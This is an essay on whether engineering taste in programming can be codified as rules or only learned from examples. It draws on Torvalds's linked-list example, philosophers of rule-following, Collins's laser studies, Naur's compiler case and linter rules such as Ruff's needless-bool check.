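# Whether engineering taste can be written down as rules or only learned from examples

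## What engineering taste is, and what writing it down would mean

Engineering taste is the ability to tell better from worse among programs that all work. Programmers use it when they choose between two ways of writing a function, or when they reject a colleague's change that is correct but clumsy. They disagree about how people learn it. Some think most of it could be written down in a good enough style guide. Others think programmers learn it only by reading good code and having experienced people correct their own code. The question is now a practical one, because companies that train and instruct AI systems to write code have to convey the standard to them somehow.

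The best-known illustration comes from Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and the version-control program git. In February 2016 he talked about good taste in code in an on-stage interview with TED's Chris Anderson, as the Linux Foundation reported in *Linus Torvalds Opens Code Power Session at TED2016* (2016). He compared two short C functions that remove an element from a singly linked list, a chain of elements that each hold a value and a pointer, the memory address of the next element. A separate pointer, the head, holds the address of the first element. To remove an element, a program finds whichever pointer holds its address and replaces that address with the address of the following element.

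This is the version he criticised:

```c
void remove_list_entry(node **head, node *entry)
{
    node *prev = NULL;
    node *walk = *head;

    while (walk != entry) {
        prev = walk;
        walk = walk->next;
    }

    if (!prev)
        *head = entry->next;
    else
        prev->next = entry->next;
}
```

`prev` starts as NULL, a pointer that leads nowhere, and `walk` starts at the first element. The loop moves both along the chain, with `prev` one step behind, until `walk` reaches the element to remove. If that element is the first, the loop never runs and `prev` is still NULL, which is why the function needs the `if`. The two branches cover all cases, since the function changes the head if `prev` is NULL and otherwise changes the `next` pointer of the element `prev` points to.

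And this is the version he preferred:

```c
void remove_list_entry(node **head, node *entry)
{
    node **indirect = head;

    while (*indirect != entry)
        indirect = &(*indirect)->next;

    *indirect = entry->next;
}
```

`indirect` holds the address of a pointer, whereas `walk` held the address of an element. (In C, `*` fetches what is stored at an address and `&` takes the address of something.) `indirect` starts as the address of the head. Until the pointer stored at that address points to the element to remove, the loop keeps setting `indirect` to the address of the current element's `next` field. When the loop stops, `indirect` holds the address of the pointer to the unwanted element, and the last line overwrites that pointer. Because the head and the `next` fields are both pointers, the same line works for either.

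Crosley (2026), in *Engineering Philosophy*, quotes the reason Torvalds gave on stage, which is that a programmer can sometimes look at a problem differently so that "a special case goes away and becomes the normal case". Crosley adds that the special case came from treating the head of the list as different from the rest, not from the problem itself, and that code without it has fewer places to go wrong.

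Torvalds had used the same example four years earlier, in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Answers Your Questions*, where he gave different reasons for the same verdict. He wrote that people who write the branch do not understand pointers, and that he likes code whose author has thought about the details and about helping the compiler generate efficient machine code. An expert asked for the rule behind a judgment may therefore give only one of several reasons for it.

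Some programmers reject the verdict. In a forum thread titled *Applying the Linus Torvalds "Good Taste" Coding Requirement (article)*, commenters objected that saving an instruction is not work to bill a client for, and that the trick is hard to generalise because it relies on how pointers behave in one family of languages. They also noted, correctly, that neither version checks whether the element is in the list, so both fail if it is absent. No test of their results can distinguish the two functions, so whatever makes one better is something those tests don't measure.

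### Idiom, appropriate abstraction and minimality

Most judgments of this kind concern one of three things. The simplest is idiom, the usual way of expressing something in a language or project. Many languages have `map` and `filter`, which transform or select the items of a list without an explicit loop. Sean Goedecke notes in *What is "good taste" in software engineering?* (2025) that Go leaves them out for principled reasons. A programmer who builds homemade versions to avoid loops will therefore write Go that works but looks foreign to other Go programmers.

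Appropriate abstraction means sharing or generalising code where that makes later change easier, and refraining where it does not. Take two lines with the same arithmetic:

```python
total   = price * 1.2      # add 20% sales tax
timeout = expected * 1.2   # allow 20% extra time
```

A programmer who dislikes repetition might replace both lines with one function, `add_twenty_percent`. When the tax rate changes, somebody edits that function and the timeouts change too. If both lines had computed sales tax, sharing a function would have been right. The lines would look almost the same in either case. The difference is why each number might change, which depends on facts outside the program.

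Minimality means changing and adding only what the task needs. Suppose the task is to remove stray spaces from a name before saving it:

```python
save(name.strip())
save(clean(name, strip=True, lowercase=False, max_length=None))
```

Either line works, but the longer one adds a new function and two settings that nobody requested, and later programmers will have to read, test and maintain them.

### Where the judging happens

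On most software projects, programmers use this judgment when somebody proposes a change. The proposal, called a pull request, is a set of edits that the author asks the project to accept, usually with a short explanation. Other programmers read the edits and comment on them, which is called code review. A maintainer, who has authority over the project, then merges the change or rejects it. On the Linux kernel, as Crosley describes it, the maintainers of each subsystem review changes and send the ones they accept upward in pull requests, and Torvalds merges the work of people he trusts because he cannot read most of the code himself. He also handed git over to someone he trusted, Junio Hamano. When a Slashdot reader asked whether a certain extension belonged in git, a question another project might have settled with a document, Torvalds declined to comment and said he trusted Hamano, who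 had "shown great taste".

Reviewers see failures of all three kinds. Strategize Your Career's *The engineer AI can't replace*, a newsletter article about careless use of AI tools, describes pull requests that compile and pass their tests but make no sense to a reader. A new file might duplicate logic that exists three folders away, or a function might solve a problem nobody raised. Its author also reviewed a change in which an AI tool had set up authentication by copying a pattern from another service in the same repository. The pattern suited that service but was wrong for this one, and nothing in the example indicated where it applied.

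A linter can do part of the checking without a reviewer. It is a program that reads source code without running it and reports patterns its developers consider faulty or ugly. Dave Griffith (2026), in *What Do Engineers Mean When We Say "Taste"?*, an essay in his newsletter *Dancing with Robots*, recalls building one in 2004 for IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used code editor. Each inspection was a small piece of code that searched a program's syntax tree, a structured representation of its text, for one kind of mistake. The team expected a couple of dozen inspections and ended with hundreds. By Griffith's account, the code for each was straightforward, and the value was in decisions such as how likely a mistake should be before the tool interrupts a programmer, and whether to show a warning, a suggestion or nothing.

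A rubric is a list of written criteria, often weighted, that a person or a model uses to score a piece of work. A rubric for pull requests might add three points for reusing existing functions and subtract two for edits unrelated to the task. If a developer uses the total score to train a model, the training rewards whatever raises the score, including behavior the rubric's author didn't mean to encourage.

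A reward model works from judgments and needs no list of criteria. People look at two outputs, A and B, and say which they prefer. Training then adjusts a model that gives each output a number, r, so that the numbers reproduce the choices. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. After training on many comparisons, the model can score outputs no person has seen, and a developer can use those scores to train another model to write code. The people making the comparisons don't have to explain why A was better, and any pattern in their choices is stored in the model's numerical parameters, where a person cannot simply read it.

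### Two recent definitions of taste

Goedecke defines taste as the ability to adopt the engineering values that fit the current project. He lists eight values, including speed, readability, correctness, portability and ease of scaling to more users. He argues that no project can have all of them in full, because past some point making code faster also makes it less readable. A programmer's taste is the order in which they rank the values. Goedecke prefers `map` and `filter` to loops because they tend to make code easier to reason about and they rule out a common class of counting errors. Other programmers prefer loops because their performance is easier to predict and they are easier to extend to, say, taking two items at a time. He attributes this disagreement to different values rather than a difference in skill.

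Goedecke describes bad taste as a mismatch between a programmer's values and the project, caused mostly by inflexibility. He compares a programmer with bad taste to a broken compass that points north only in certain spots. This helps explain the quarrel over Torvalds's linked list, since a kernel programmer has reason to rank efficient code highly, while a contractor who bills by the hour might reasonably put quick delivery ahead of it.

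Griffith treats taste as calibration. The stdlib collection's summary of *What Do Engineers Mean When We Say "Taste"?* describes a programmer adjusting dozens of interacting dials: how much effort a function deserves, whether to build a general mechanism or write only the case needed today, whether to follow an existing pattern or break with it. These choices fall under product thinking (building the right thing), system thinking (building it so that it survives real use) and quality (knowing where to be rigorous and where rough work will do). For example, a March deadline is a product decision that rules out the ideal design, which in turn determines which modules may be rough and which must be solid.

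The definitions differ on whether taste requires technical skill. For Goedecke, a technically weak engineer can have good taste, much as a person who cannot cook can tell good food from bad. Calibration, as Griffith defines it, depends on deep knowledge of what is technically possible, so a weak engineer could not have much of it.

They also have different consequences for writing taste down. A team could put a ranking of values on one page, but it would settle less than the team hoped. Goedecke points out that two engineers who both prize readability may still disagree, one wanting short functions and the other wanting fewer layers of functions calling functions. Interacting dials look harder to write down. Ten dials with three settings each allow 59,049 combinations, and the stdlib summary concludes that taste of this sort cannot become a checklist. That conclusion holds for a checklist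 that scores each item separately, but not for every text, because factors that interact can still follow a short rule. For example, the cost of an order depends on price and quantity jointly, and one multiplication covers every case.

Both essays rest on their authors' working experience, and neither reports a measurement. Goedecke proposes testing taste by whether the projects whose design decisions you agreed with tend to succeed, across several different kinds of project. That would take years, and projects fail for many reasons unrelated to design. Both definitions also cover more than the ability to rank working programs. Griffith's, for example, includes choosing what to build at all. The ability to rank programs is easier to study, because a researcher can put two side by side and ask which is better. Modern Descartes' blog essay *Taste* (2025) similarly observes that although the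 experience of food is subjective, people can generally agree which of two comparable dishes is tastier.

### Three strengths of "written down"

The claim that taste can be written down might mean that a program can check it. For the linked list, a linter could flag any function that tests whether `prev` is NULL before it relinks a list. Such a checkable rule would catch many copies of the code Torvalds disliked, but it would miss a needless special case in a billing system that has no lists.

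A weaker requirement is that a competent reader can apply the text. Crosley writes, for example, that an `if` that handles "the first one", "the empty case" or "the admin user" usually means that the data model is slightly wrong and needs a better representation. This is a maxim, a written principle that the reader must interpret each time. The reader has to judge which cases fall outside "usually", since some admin users do need separate treatment. Maxims can also conflict with one another.

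The most ambitious claim is that a reader can use a finite text to predict an expert's verdicts on new cases. To test it, a researcher would give someone the text, show them programs it does not discuss, and compare their answers with the expert's. A veteran of the Linux kernel could guess many of Torvalds's verdicts without the text, so a veteran's high score would be weak evidence that the text works. A fair test therefore compares the same reader's answers with and without the text. Experts also disagree with each other, so the rate at which they agree is a sensible benchmark for the text.

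A text can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A program can enforce a limit on line length, but knowing the limit doesn't help much in predicting what a maintainer will merge. A long file of annotated past decisions might be enough to predict that quite well, even though no linter could apply it.

### Two readings of "only learned from examples"

The opposite claim is ambiguous too. It can mean that nobody has stated the standard yet. *Taste is a proxy for science* (2026), a short blog post, takes this view, describing taste as "the thing we've yet to fully describe". Griffith leans the same way. He found almost no literature on how engineers know what they know, and he offers his own breakdown of taste as a first attempt. His inspections are some evidence for this reading, because a loose sense that code was "subtly wrong" turned out to contain hundreds of patterns that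 people could state precisely, far more than the team had guessed. They are weaker evidence that all of taste could eventually be stated, since every new inspection required at least half a dozen further judgments.

It can also mean that nobody could state the standard, however long they tried. *An illustration of good taste in code*, a tutorial on Torvalds's example, comes close to this when it says that taste does not come from a book and that people absorb it over years of work with those who have it. The tutorial then explains in writing how to get from the version with the branch to the version without it. Both branches assign the same value, `entry->next`, so a new variable can hold the address of the pointer that receives it. The loop can update that variable, which makes `prev` unnecessary. `walk` is unnecessary too, because it only copies the pointer whose address the variable already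 holds. A student could follow each step. The steps do not tell the student to keep looking after the tests have passed, or which of many possible rewrites is worth trying, and perhaps this is the part the tutorial means when it says taste does not come from a book. It gives no argument that words could never convey it. Philosophers do have arguments that rules must stop giving guidance at some point, and those need separate treatment.

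Much writing on taste is compatible with either reading. Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *But where does taste come from?*, defines taste as a sense of whether something is good or bad, drawn from experience and intuition, "without necessarily being able to explain why". But a programmer who cannot explain a judgment may have a colleague who can, and a researcher with a thousand of that programmer's judgments may find a pattern that neither of them had noticed. How people learn something also doesn't determine whether anyone can state it as rules. Children learn their first language from examples, for instance, but linguists have written down much of its grammar.

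Engineers' silence about taste may have partly social causes. Griffith compares engineers to the test pilots in Tom Wolfe's book *The Right Stuff*, who recognised a quality in one another but never spoke of it directly, which helped to keep other people out. An essay on taste from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarises a similar argument by the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu that talk of taste often conceals a concern with status. If insiders have left the standard unwritten because vagueness suits them, a determined outsider might still write it down.

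Much of the disagreement over engineering taste comes from mixing these claims. A programmer who says taste can be written down may be thinking of a maxim that helped a junior colleague, while one who denies it may be thinking of a linter that passed a terrible pull request. Both can be right. They really disagree only if one thinks a finite text could let a reader without the expert's experience predict the expert's verdicts, and the other thinks any text would miss some of them, however much work went into it.

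## Arguments that rules must run out, and the replies

The oldest argument that a written standard must leave some verdicts open concerns the step from a rule to a case. Immanuel Kant gave it in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He defined judgment as the capacity "to distinguish whether something falls under a given rule", in the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* quotes. A teacher could give a pupil who lacks this capacity a second rule about when to apply the first, but the pupil would need the same capacity to apply the second. Kant concluded that people can practise judgment but cannot get it from instructions. He wrote that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still blunder in applying them. He thought the great use of examples was to sharpen judgment.

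Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, turned the same thought against the idea that acting intelligently means consulting instructions first. He imagined a strong chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent learns them by heart and can recite them on demand, yet still plays stupidly, because he cannot apply them to the position in front of him. In steps, the argument is this:

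1. A person who uses a rule has to recognise which cases it covers.
2. People do this well or badly, so it takes skill.
3. If the skill consisted of following a second rule, the person would need skill to apply the second rule too, and so on for ever.
4. People do manage to apply rules, so at some point they must rely on a skill that does not consist of following a rule.

In the earlier example, two lines of code increase a price and a waiting time by 20 per cent each. A style guide might begin with "put repeated calculations into one function", which gives the wrong answer there. Its author could change this to "share a calculation only if both uses would change for the same reason", which gives the right one. But a travel company's program might add 20 per cent tax to both train tickets and hotel rooms. One authority sets both rates, but it could cut the hotel rate alone to help tourism,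 so it is unclear whether the two uses would change for the same reason. The author can add a third rule that two rates have the same reason to change if a single law sets both, but somebody will eventually have to decide what counts as a single law.

Each addition settled a case that the previous version got wrong or left open. Because of the regress, the author never finishes, but the remaining cases could be common or rare. A linter avoids the regress because its developers do the judging beforehand and no reader has to interpret anything.

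In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 but after 1,000 writes 1,004 and 1,008, believing he is going on in the same way. The teacher can point to the earlier numbers, but they fit both readings, and the pupil could misread any further explanation too. The sociologist Harry Collins applies this to algebra in *The TEA Set* (1974). Anyone who can solve an equation knows that x means the same in chalk as in print, that a capital X may mean something else, and much more. As the list of such rules grows, it starts to look like a list of every past use of x, which is no guide to the next use.

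Nobody could list every circumstance that affects whether a variable name is a good one. The name `i` is fine for a counter in a short loop, but it is a poor name if the loop runs to eighty lines, and a confusing one in a program about electric circuits, where engineers use `i` for current.

Wittgenstein's pupil had plenty of examples, though, and still continued the series incorrectly. The AI tool that copied a sound authentication pattern into the wrong service made the same kind of mistake. Examples need interpreting too, so the argument applies to them as much as to rules. It therefore doesn't show that taste must be passed on through examples.

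Wittgenstein thought that people with the same training usually grasp a rule without interpreting it, so he did not conclude that rules are useless. He also thought that an explanation only has to prevent the misunderstandings that would actually occur without it. An author writing for experienced Go programmers can therefore leave out nearly everything in the list about `i`.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson attacked Ryle's version of the argument in *Knowing How* (2001). In their view, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows that a particular way of riding is a way for her to ride, which is knowledge of a fact. They also deny that people have to consider a fact before they can use it. Someone who turns a doorknob and pushes is using the knowledge that this opens the door, usually without thinking about it. If people can use knowledge without first consulting it, the endless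 series in Ryle's argument never starts.

Stanley and Williamson's argument gives little help to anyone who has to write a style guide. They add that the cyclist must know the relevant fact in a practical way. Someone who can't ride may watch a cyclist and think "that is a way for me to do it" without yet knowing how. Similarly, a senior programmer may know that *this* is the way to divide a module, and be able to do it or point at an example, but be unable to describe it in a guide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle meant by "knowing that" the use of recipes or other instructions to guide one's actions. A style guide is that kind of instruction, so his warning about guides still applies even if he was wrong about knowledge in general. Stanley and Williamson's argument does show that a reviewer who recites no rules while reading code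 may still be relying on facts, and she may find some of them easy to state when asked.

### Elegant and over-engineered code

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the British philosopher Frank Sibley separated features that anyone with normal senses and intelligence can notice, such as a curve or a pale colour, from qualities people name in their verdicts, such as grace and delicacy, which take taste to notice. A vase might be delicate because of its curves and colour, but a small change in either could spoil the delicacy, and another vase with similar curves and colour might be merely insipid. Sibley concluded that no list of plain features, however long, can guarantee that something is delicate. Such a list can at most rule a quality out. For example, a painting done entirely in pale colours cannot be garish.

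"Elegant" behaves this way when programmers use it of code. Both of these Python functions return the larger of two whole numbers:

```python
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    return b

def larger(a, b):
    return (a + b + abs(a - b)) // 2
```

The second function adds the two numbers and the distance between them, which always gives twice the larger number, and then halves the result. It takes one line and has no branch, the feature that made Torvalds prefer the shorter list function. Few programmers would call it elegant, though, because a reader has to do some algebra to see that it returns the larger number. Avoiding a special case has almost no value here, although it mattered a great deal in the linked list.

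Whether code is "over-engineered" depends even less on what is in the code. Suppose an online shop takes payments through one company, and a programmer writes a general mechanism for adding others. Colleagues will call the mechanism over-engineered if the shop never changes its payment company, but they will call the same code sensible if a contract with a second company starts next month.

That example also points to the reply, which is that code has a purpose and a vase need not have one. Kant left room for something similar when he distinguished free beauty from the adherent beauty of things such as buildings, which people judge partly by what the building is for. Programmers who call code over-engineered mean largely that its generality will cost more than it saves, and they can write that down. Let C be the cost of building and maintaining the general mechanism, S the work it would save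 if somebody needed it, and p the probability that somebody will. The mechanism is worth building if

p × S > C

Suppose the mechanism takes three days to build and would save eight if a second payment company were added. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the expected saving is only 0.8 days and the mechanism is over-engineered. Once the contract is signed, the probability is close to 1 and the mechanism is worth building. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur makes the same point about built-in flexibility in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He observes that programmers have to design, write, test and describe each piece of it, and that its usefulness depends entirely on future events.

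Applying the inequality takes no taste, but estimating its values takes judgment, because nobody knows p in advance. Programmers do find out later whether a second payment company was added, so over many such decisions one programmer's estimates can turn out better than another's. Critics who disagree about a vase have no comparable way to settle it. The reply applies less fully to "elegant" than to "over-engineered", since part of the pleasure programmers take in the shorter list function has nothing to do with later work.

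Sibley's claim is also about whether features guarantee elegance. A feature that doesn't guarantee elegance can still predict it well, and good prediction is enough for a text that only has to match an expert's verdicts most of the time.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued that "we can know more than we can tell" because of the way we hold some of our knowledge. His standard example, retold in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), was that a person can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to say how. Polanyi thought that people recognise a whole by relying on particulars they are not attending to. If they attend to the particulars, the skill breaks down, as when a pianist falters after starting to think about his fingers, so they cannot describe the particulars while using them.

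A reviewer may feel uneasy about a pull request before she has found the offending line. If she had to justify every reaction as she read, she might well review worse, like a pianist who thinks about fingering while performing. But she can look for the reasons for her unease afterwards, just as a piano teacher can describe the fingering.

Polanyi also argued that people need tacit knowledge even to see a problem, because a person with no inkling of the answer would not know what to look for. Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, replied in 1976 that a searcher needs only a way to produce candidates and a test that recognises a solution. For example, mathematicians can state exactly what would settle Goldbach's conjecture without knowing whether it is true. The reply works less well for taste, because every correct rewrite of a function passes a project's tests, and people need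 taste to choose among those rewrites.

### Laboratories that had only the written sources

Polanyi relied mostly on everyday experience, while Collins studied laboratories' attempts to copy a device called the TEA laser. This gas laser works at atmospheric pressure, and the difficult part of building one is sending an even electrical discharge through the gas before an arc forms. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the first one in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members at length and later visited five North American laboratories from which the technique had come.

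Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the sources included unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from people with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device. One British group made what seemed to be an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

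Sometimes the people with the knowledge did not know which parts of it mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to machine them very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do so could not overcome the difficulties. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

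Collins's own evidence shows a serious flaw in the study as a test of what writing can do. Many of the articles were not meant to explain how to build the laser. The early ones were written to claim priority, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article never contains enough for anyone else to do it. The British universities were also competing with one another, and they answered visitors' questions but volunteered little else. A much fuller article appeared later, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When Collins wrote, an American laboratory was trying to build the laser from that article, though it had begun by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. He did not yet know the result, and he did not rule out that someone could succeed from publications alone.

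Software also differs from a laser in that an exact copy of a program does what the original does on the same kind of machine, so programmers rarely have trouble reproducing good code. The hard part is adding to it without making it worse, and the laser is at best a partial guide to learning that.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins came to think that he had conflated different kinds of tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he defends a division into three kinds. The programming examples in the table do not come from Collins.

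| Kind | Why it is not in words | Example from programming | Could somebody put it into words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | People keep it secret, or do not realise that others need it | Two settings have the same value by coincidence, and only their author knows | Yes, a piece at a time |
| Somatic | It depends on how human bodies and brains work | Typing without looking at the keys | In principle, through scientific research |
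| Collective | It belongs to a community and its way of life | How much repetition Go programmers put up with before somebody objects | Not in any way that Collins can foresee |

Collins says relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", and he now thinks that much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind. This is a large concession, because it means that the case many people cite for knowledge beyond words is mainly about things that somebody could have said. While such knowledge stays unsaid, it feels no different from the other two kinds to a person who lacks it, because the only way to get it is to spend time with someone who has it. The need for personal contact is therefore poor evidence that knowledge is tacit for any deep reason. A passage from the 2010 book, quoted in the blog post *Breaking News* (2011), makes the same point, that the need for contact in teaching an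 action "says nothing about the nature of the knowledge".

A second laboratory study shows more clearly how such knowledge is passed on. Physicists in Moscow had reported for about twenty years that sapphire crystals, once struck, ring for an extraordinarily long time, and Western laboratories had failed to repeat the measurement. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how a Glasgow group succeeded in June 1999, after a week in Moscow and two visits from a Russian colleague. One obstacle he identifies is "mismatched salience", where a difficult experiment has so many details that the expert does not realise which ones the newcomer needs to hear about, and the newcomer does not know what to ask. Watching each other work solves the problem. But Collins also recommends adding a little more information to experimental reports, which implies that personal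 contact is not the only remedy.

Very little of engineering taste is somatic, since a programmer can judge code without any special control of the body. Much of appropriate abstraction and minimality looks relational, because a colleague often knows, and could mention, whether two calculations will change for the same reason or what a task really requires. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, notes that Collins finds relational knowledge less interesting theoretically than collective knowledge. But relational knowledge is the most interesting kind for someone writing a style guide, because it is the kind that writing can convey.

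Idiom is the most plausible example of collective knowledge in engineering taste. Normal Go is whatever Go programmers accept, and that changes as they argue and as the language gains features. A guide can record what they accept in a given year. When a new feature arrives, the guide's readers have to guess how the community will receive it, and people who have followed the community's arguments guess better. Collins argues that engineers can mechanise much of a master baker's work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people in a society expect of bread. A maintainer makes the same type of judgment when accepting a slightly clumsy change because it is good enough for the project.

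Collins does not claim that even collective tacit knowledge is impossible to explain. He says only that nobody will explain it by small steps from present knowledge, and that some genius might explain social life tomorrow. The current dispute over language models is partly about this collective kind. As Chuma and colleagues summarise it, Budding (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, which requires the right sort of internal structure. Collins and Thorne (2026) reply that scientists rely on collective tacit knowledge to decide which papers to take seriously, and that they form it in the spoken discussions of small expert groups, which language models cannot currently reach. Programmers do much of their arguing in writing, in comments on pull requests, so their standards may be easier to learn from text. If Budding is right,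 a model could absorb a standard from a mass of past text without anyone having stated it, but that would not prove that anyone could condense the standard into a guide.

### The compiler that a second group extended

Naur's essay contains the case closest to everyday judgments of taste, because its programmers had to extend a program that somebody else had designed well. Group A had written a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. Group B needed a compiler for a modestly extended version of the same language on a different computer, and decided to start from A's work. Group A supplied full documentation, including annotated program text and a lot of written discussion of the design, and agreed to give personal advice.

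B drew up plans for the extension and sent them to A for review. In several major cases, A's members found that the plans did not use facilities in the compiler's structure, although the documentation discussed those facilities at length. B had instead proposed patches that would have ruined the design's power and simplicity. A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without guidance from A. About ten years later, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible but many kinds of additions had made it useless.

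Naur does not say what the facilities were, but a small invented compiler gives the idea. It has a table that rewrites convenient forms of expression into a few basic ones:

```python
# already in the compiler
rewrite["while"] = lambda cond, body: Loop(If(cond, body, Break()))

# a new form, added in the same way
rewrite["unless"] = lambda cond, body: If(cond, Skip(), body)
```

The rest of the compiler deals only with the basic forms, so adding `unless`, which runs some code when a condition is false, takes one new line in the table. A newcomer might instead write special code for `unless` in the parts of the compiler that check for errors, speed programs up, and produce machine instructions. Both versions would pass the same tests, but with the newcomer's version, anyone who later changed how conditions work would have to remember `unless` in three extra places. Even if the documentation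 said that convenient forms belong in the table, the newcomer would still have to recognize `unless` as one of them.

Naur argues that to change a program well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles something the program already handles. He claims that people cannot express such resemblances as criteria, any more than they can express the resemblances between faces, tunes or the tastes of wines, so the knowledge that lets a programmer tell a natural extension from a patch cannot be put into rules. He calls this knowledge the programmers' theory of the program. He takes this sense of "theory" from Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do something and can also explain it and answer questions about it. Naur concludes that new programmers can get the theory only by working closely with people who have it, and that rebuilding it from documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

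The case does not support such a strong conclusion. A's members gave their corrections in words, so they could express each one once they had seen the plan it applied to. B's documents already contained the relevant facts, but B failed to connect them with the task, which is close to what Collins means by mismatched salience. A short maxim at the front of the documentation, such as "before adding anything, look for an existing facility that already does part of the job", might have prevented some of the patches. It would not have prevented all of them, because a reader can look at a facility and fail to see that it fits.

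Naur made a comparison with faces, which software can now recognise. The webcam system that Chuma and colleagues describe can identify up to 30 people at once. It turns each face into a set of numbers, none of which anyone can interpret, and compares it with stored sets. Nobody had to state the criteria of resemblance, which fits Naur's claim that people cannot. But he also thought that only someone with knowledge of the world could recognise the resemblances that matter in programming, and software can recognise resemblances between faces, at least, without that knowledge.

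His evidence is also thin. Naur reports experience, his own or that of people with first-hand contact, and does not count the decisions that B got right from the documents. B had A's advice throughout, so the case does not show how B would have done without it. The compiler's later decay is suggestive, but ten years of deadlines can spoil a design even when its authors stay. His other case has the same pattern. Programmers who had worked for years on a monitoring system of about 200,000 lines diagnosed its faults from memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the sites where it ran had documentation and full guidance, but kept getting into difficulties because they had misunderstood the documentation. The experienced group resolved these difficulties easily.

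In both cases the documents existed, but readers could not fully use them. This is stronger evidence about the limits of text than the laser study, where authors had withheld information.

### When writing costs more than it returns

The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) that a great deal of the knowledge people call tacit is merely unwritten, because writing it down would cost more than it would return. They also pointed out that a group may have learned its practice from a written source that its members no longer need to consult. An observer who sees these experts working without a text wrongly infers that none could exist.

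Suppose the maintainer of a software project keeps rejecting pull requests for the same fault. Explaining the fault takes ten minutes each time, and writing a page about it would take two hours. The page would start to save time at the thirteenth rejection, provided that contributors read it and it stays accurate. If the fault comes up twice a year, that would take more than six years, and the project may have changed by then. So it is sensible for the maintainer never to write the page, even though she could.

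This explains some facts that the philosophical arguments do not cover. The laser builders had competitive reasons to publish less than they knew, and Collins adds that journals often have no room for the tricks of the trade. It also fits the hundreds of inspections in Griffith's linter, since that much work is easier to justify for a widely used editor than for one team. Some knowledge that looked tacit becomes worth writing down when more readers need it.

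The economists' account has trouble explaining Naur's compiler case. Group A had already written extensive documentation, and group B, which wanted to understand it, still went wrong in several major cases. More documentation might have helped, but probably with diminishing returns. When a community shares a standard, the cost also recurs, because somebody has to revise the guide whenever the community changes its mind. The economic account also risks explaining too much, because if it can assume any cost of writing, however high, "too expensive" becomes hard to distinguish from "impossible". But it does make the testable prediction that people will write more down when writing gets cheaper or when more readers stand to benefit.

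### How much an incomplete text can do

None of the arguments for the limits of rules shows how much rules miss. Suppose one style guide lets a newcomer predict 90 of a maintainer's next 100 verdicts, and another lets them do no better than guessing. The regress argument applies equally to both, because readers of either guide must at some point apply a rule without a further rule for how to apply it. Sibley's argument also applies equally to both, since neither guide can list features that guarantee elegance. If both arguments are right, even the better guide will miss something, but they give no reason to think it will miss much.

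The studies of working groups come closer to measuring how much a text helps. Collins found that the kind of written sources physicists published were not enough to build a laser, and Naur found that good documentation was not enough to protect a good design. But neither compared people who had the text with similar people who had none, so neither measured the difference it made. On the other side, the economists' argument makes the absence of a text poor evidence that nobody could write one, but it cannot establish how good the text would be. To find that out, somebody would have to write the text and compare how well similar readers predict an expert's verdicts with and without it.

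## Rules a program can check: formatters, linters and metrics

Whoever writes a checkable rule has to describe bad code using only features that a program can find in the text. This is easy for some parts of engineering taste and very hard for others.

### From source code to a warning

Ruff, a linter for Python made by the company Astral, has a rule against code like this:

```python
def is_adult(age):
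    if age >= 18:
        return True
    else:
        return False
```

The comparison `age >= 18` is already True or False, so an experienced Python programmer would just write `return age >= 18`. Astral's *needless-bool (SIM103)* recommends this kind of replacement.

Ruff first parses the file, which means that it splits the text into names, keywords and symbols and builds a syntax tree from them. The tree for this function contains the following piece:

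```
If
  test:  age >= 18
  body:  Return True
  else:  Return False
```

Ruff then goes through the tree node by node. At each `If` node, the rule's code checks whether one branch only returns True and the other only returns False. A branch that also wrote to a log would not match. When the pattern matches, Ruff prints the location and the message "Return the condition `age >= 18` directly", and offers to replace the four lines with one. If the condition is a plain variable `a`, the replacement is `return bool(a)`, because `a` might hold a number or a list and the original function returned only True or False.

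Astral marks the fix as unsafe because Python programmers can redefine `==` for their own types to return something other than `True` or `False`, and the shorter function would then return that value.

A rule like this catches only the forms that somebody thought of. Many programmers leave out the `else` and put `return False` on the line after the `if`, which does the same thing. Ruff missed that form until *Detect implicit else cases in needless-bool (SIM103)* (ottaviohartman, 2024) added it. The tests for that change include a program that defines its own `bool` function. Ruff still warns there but offers no fix, since `bool(a)` would call the wrong function.

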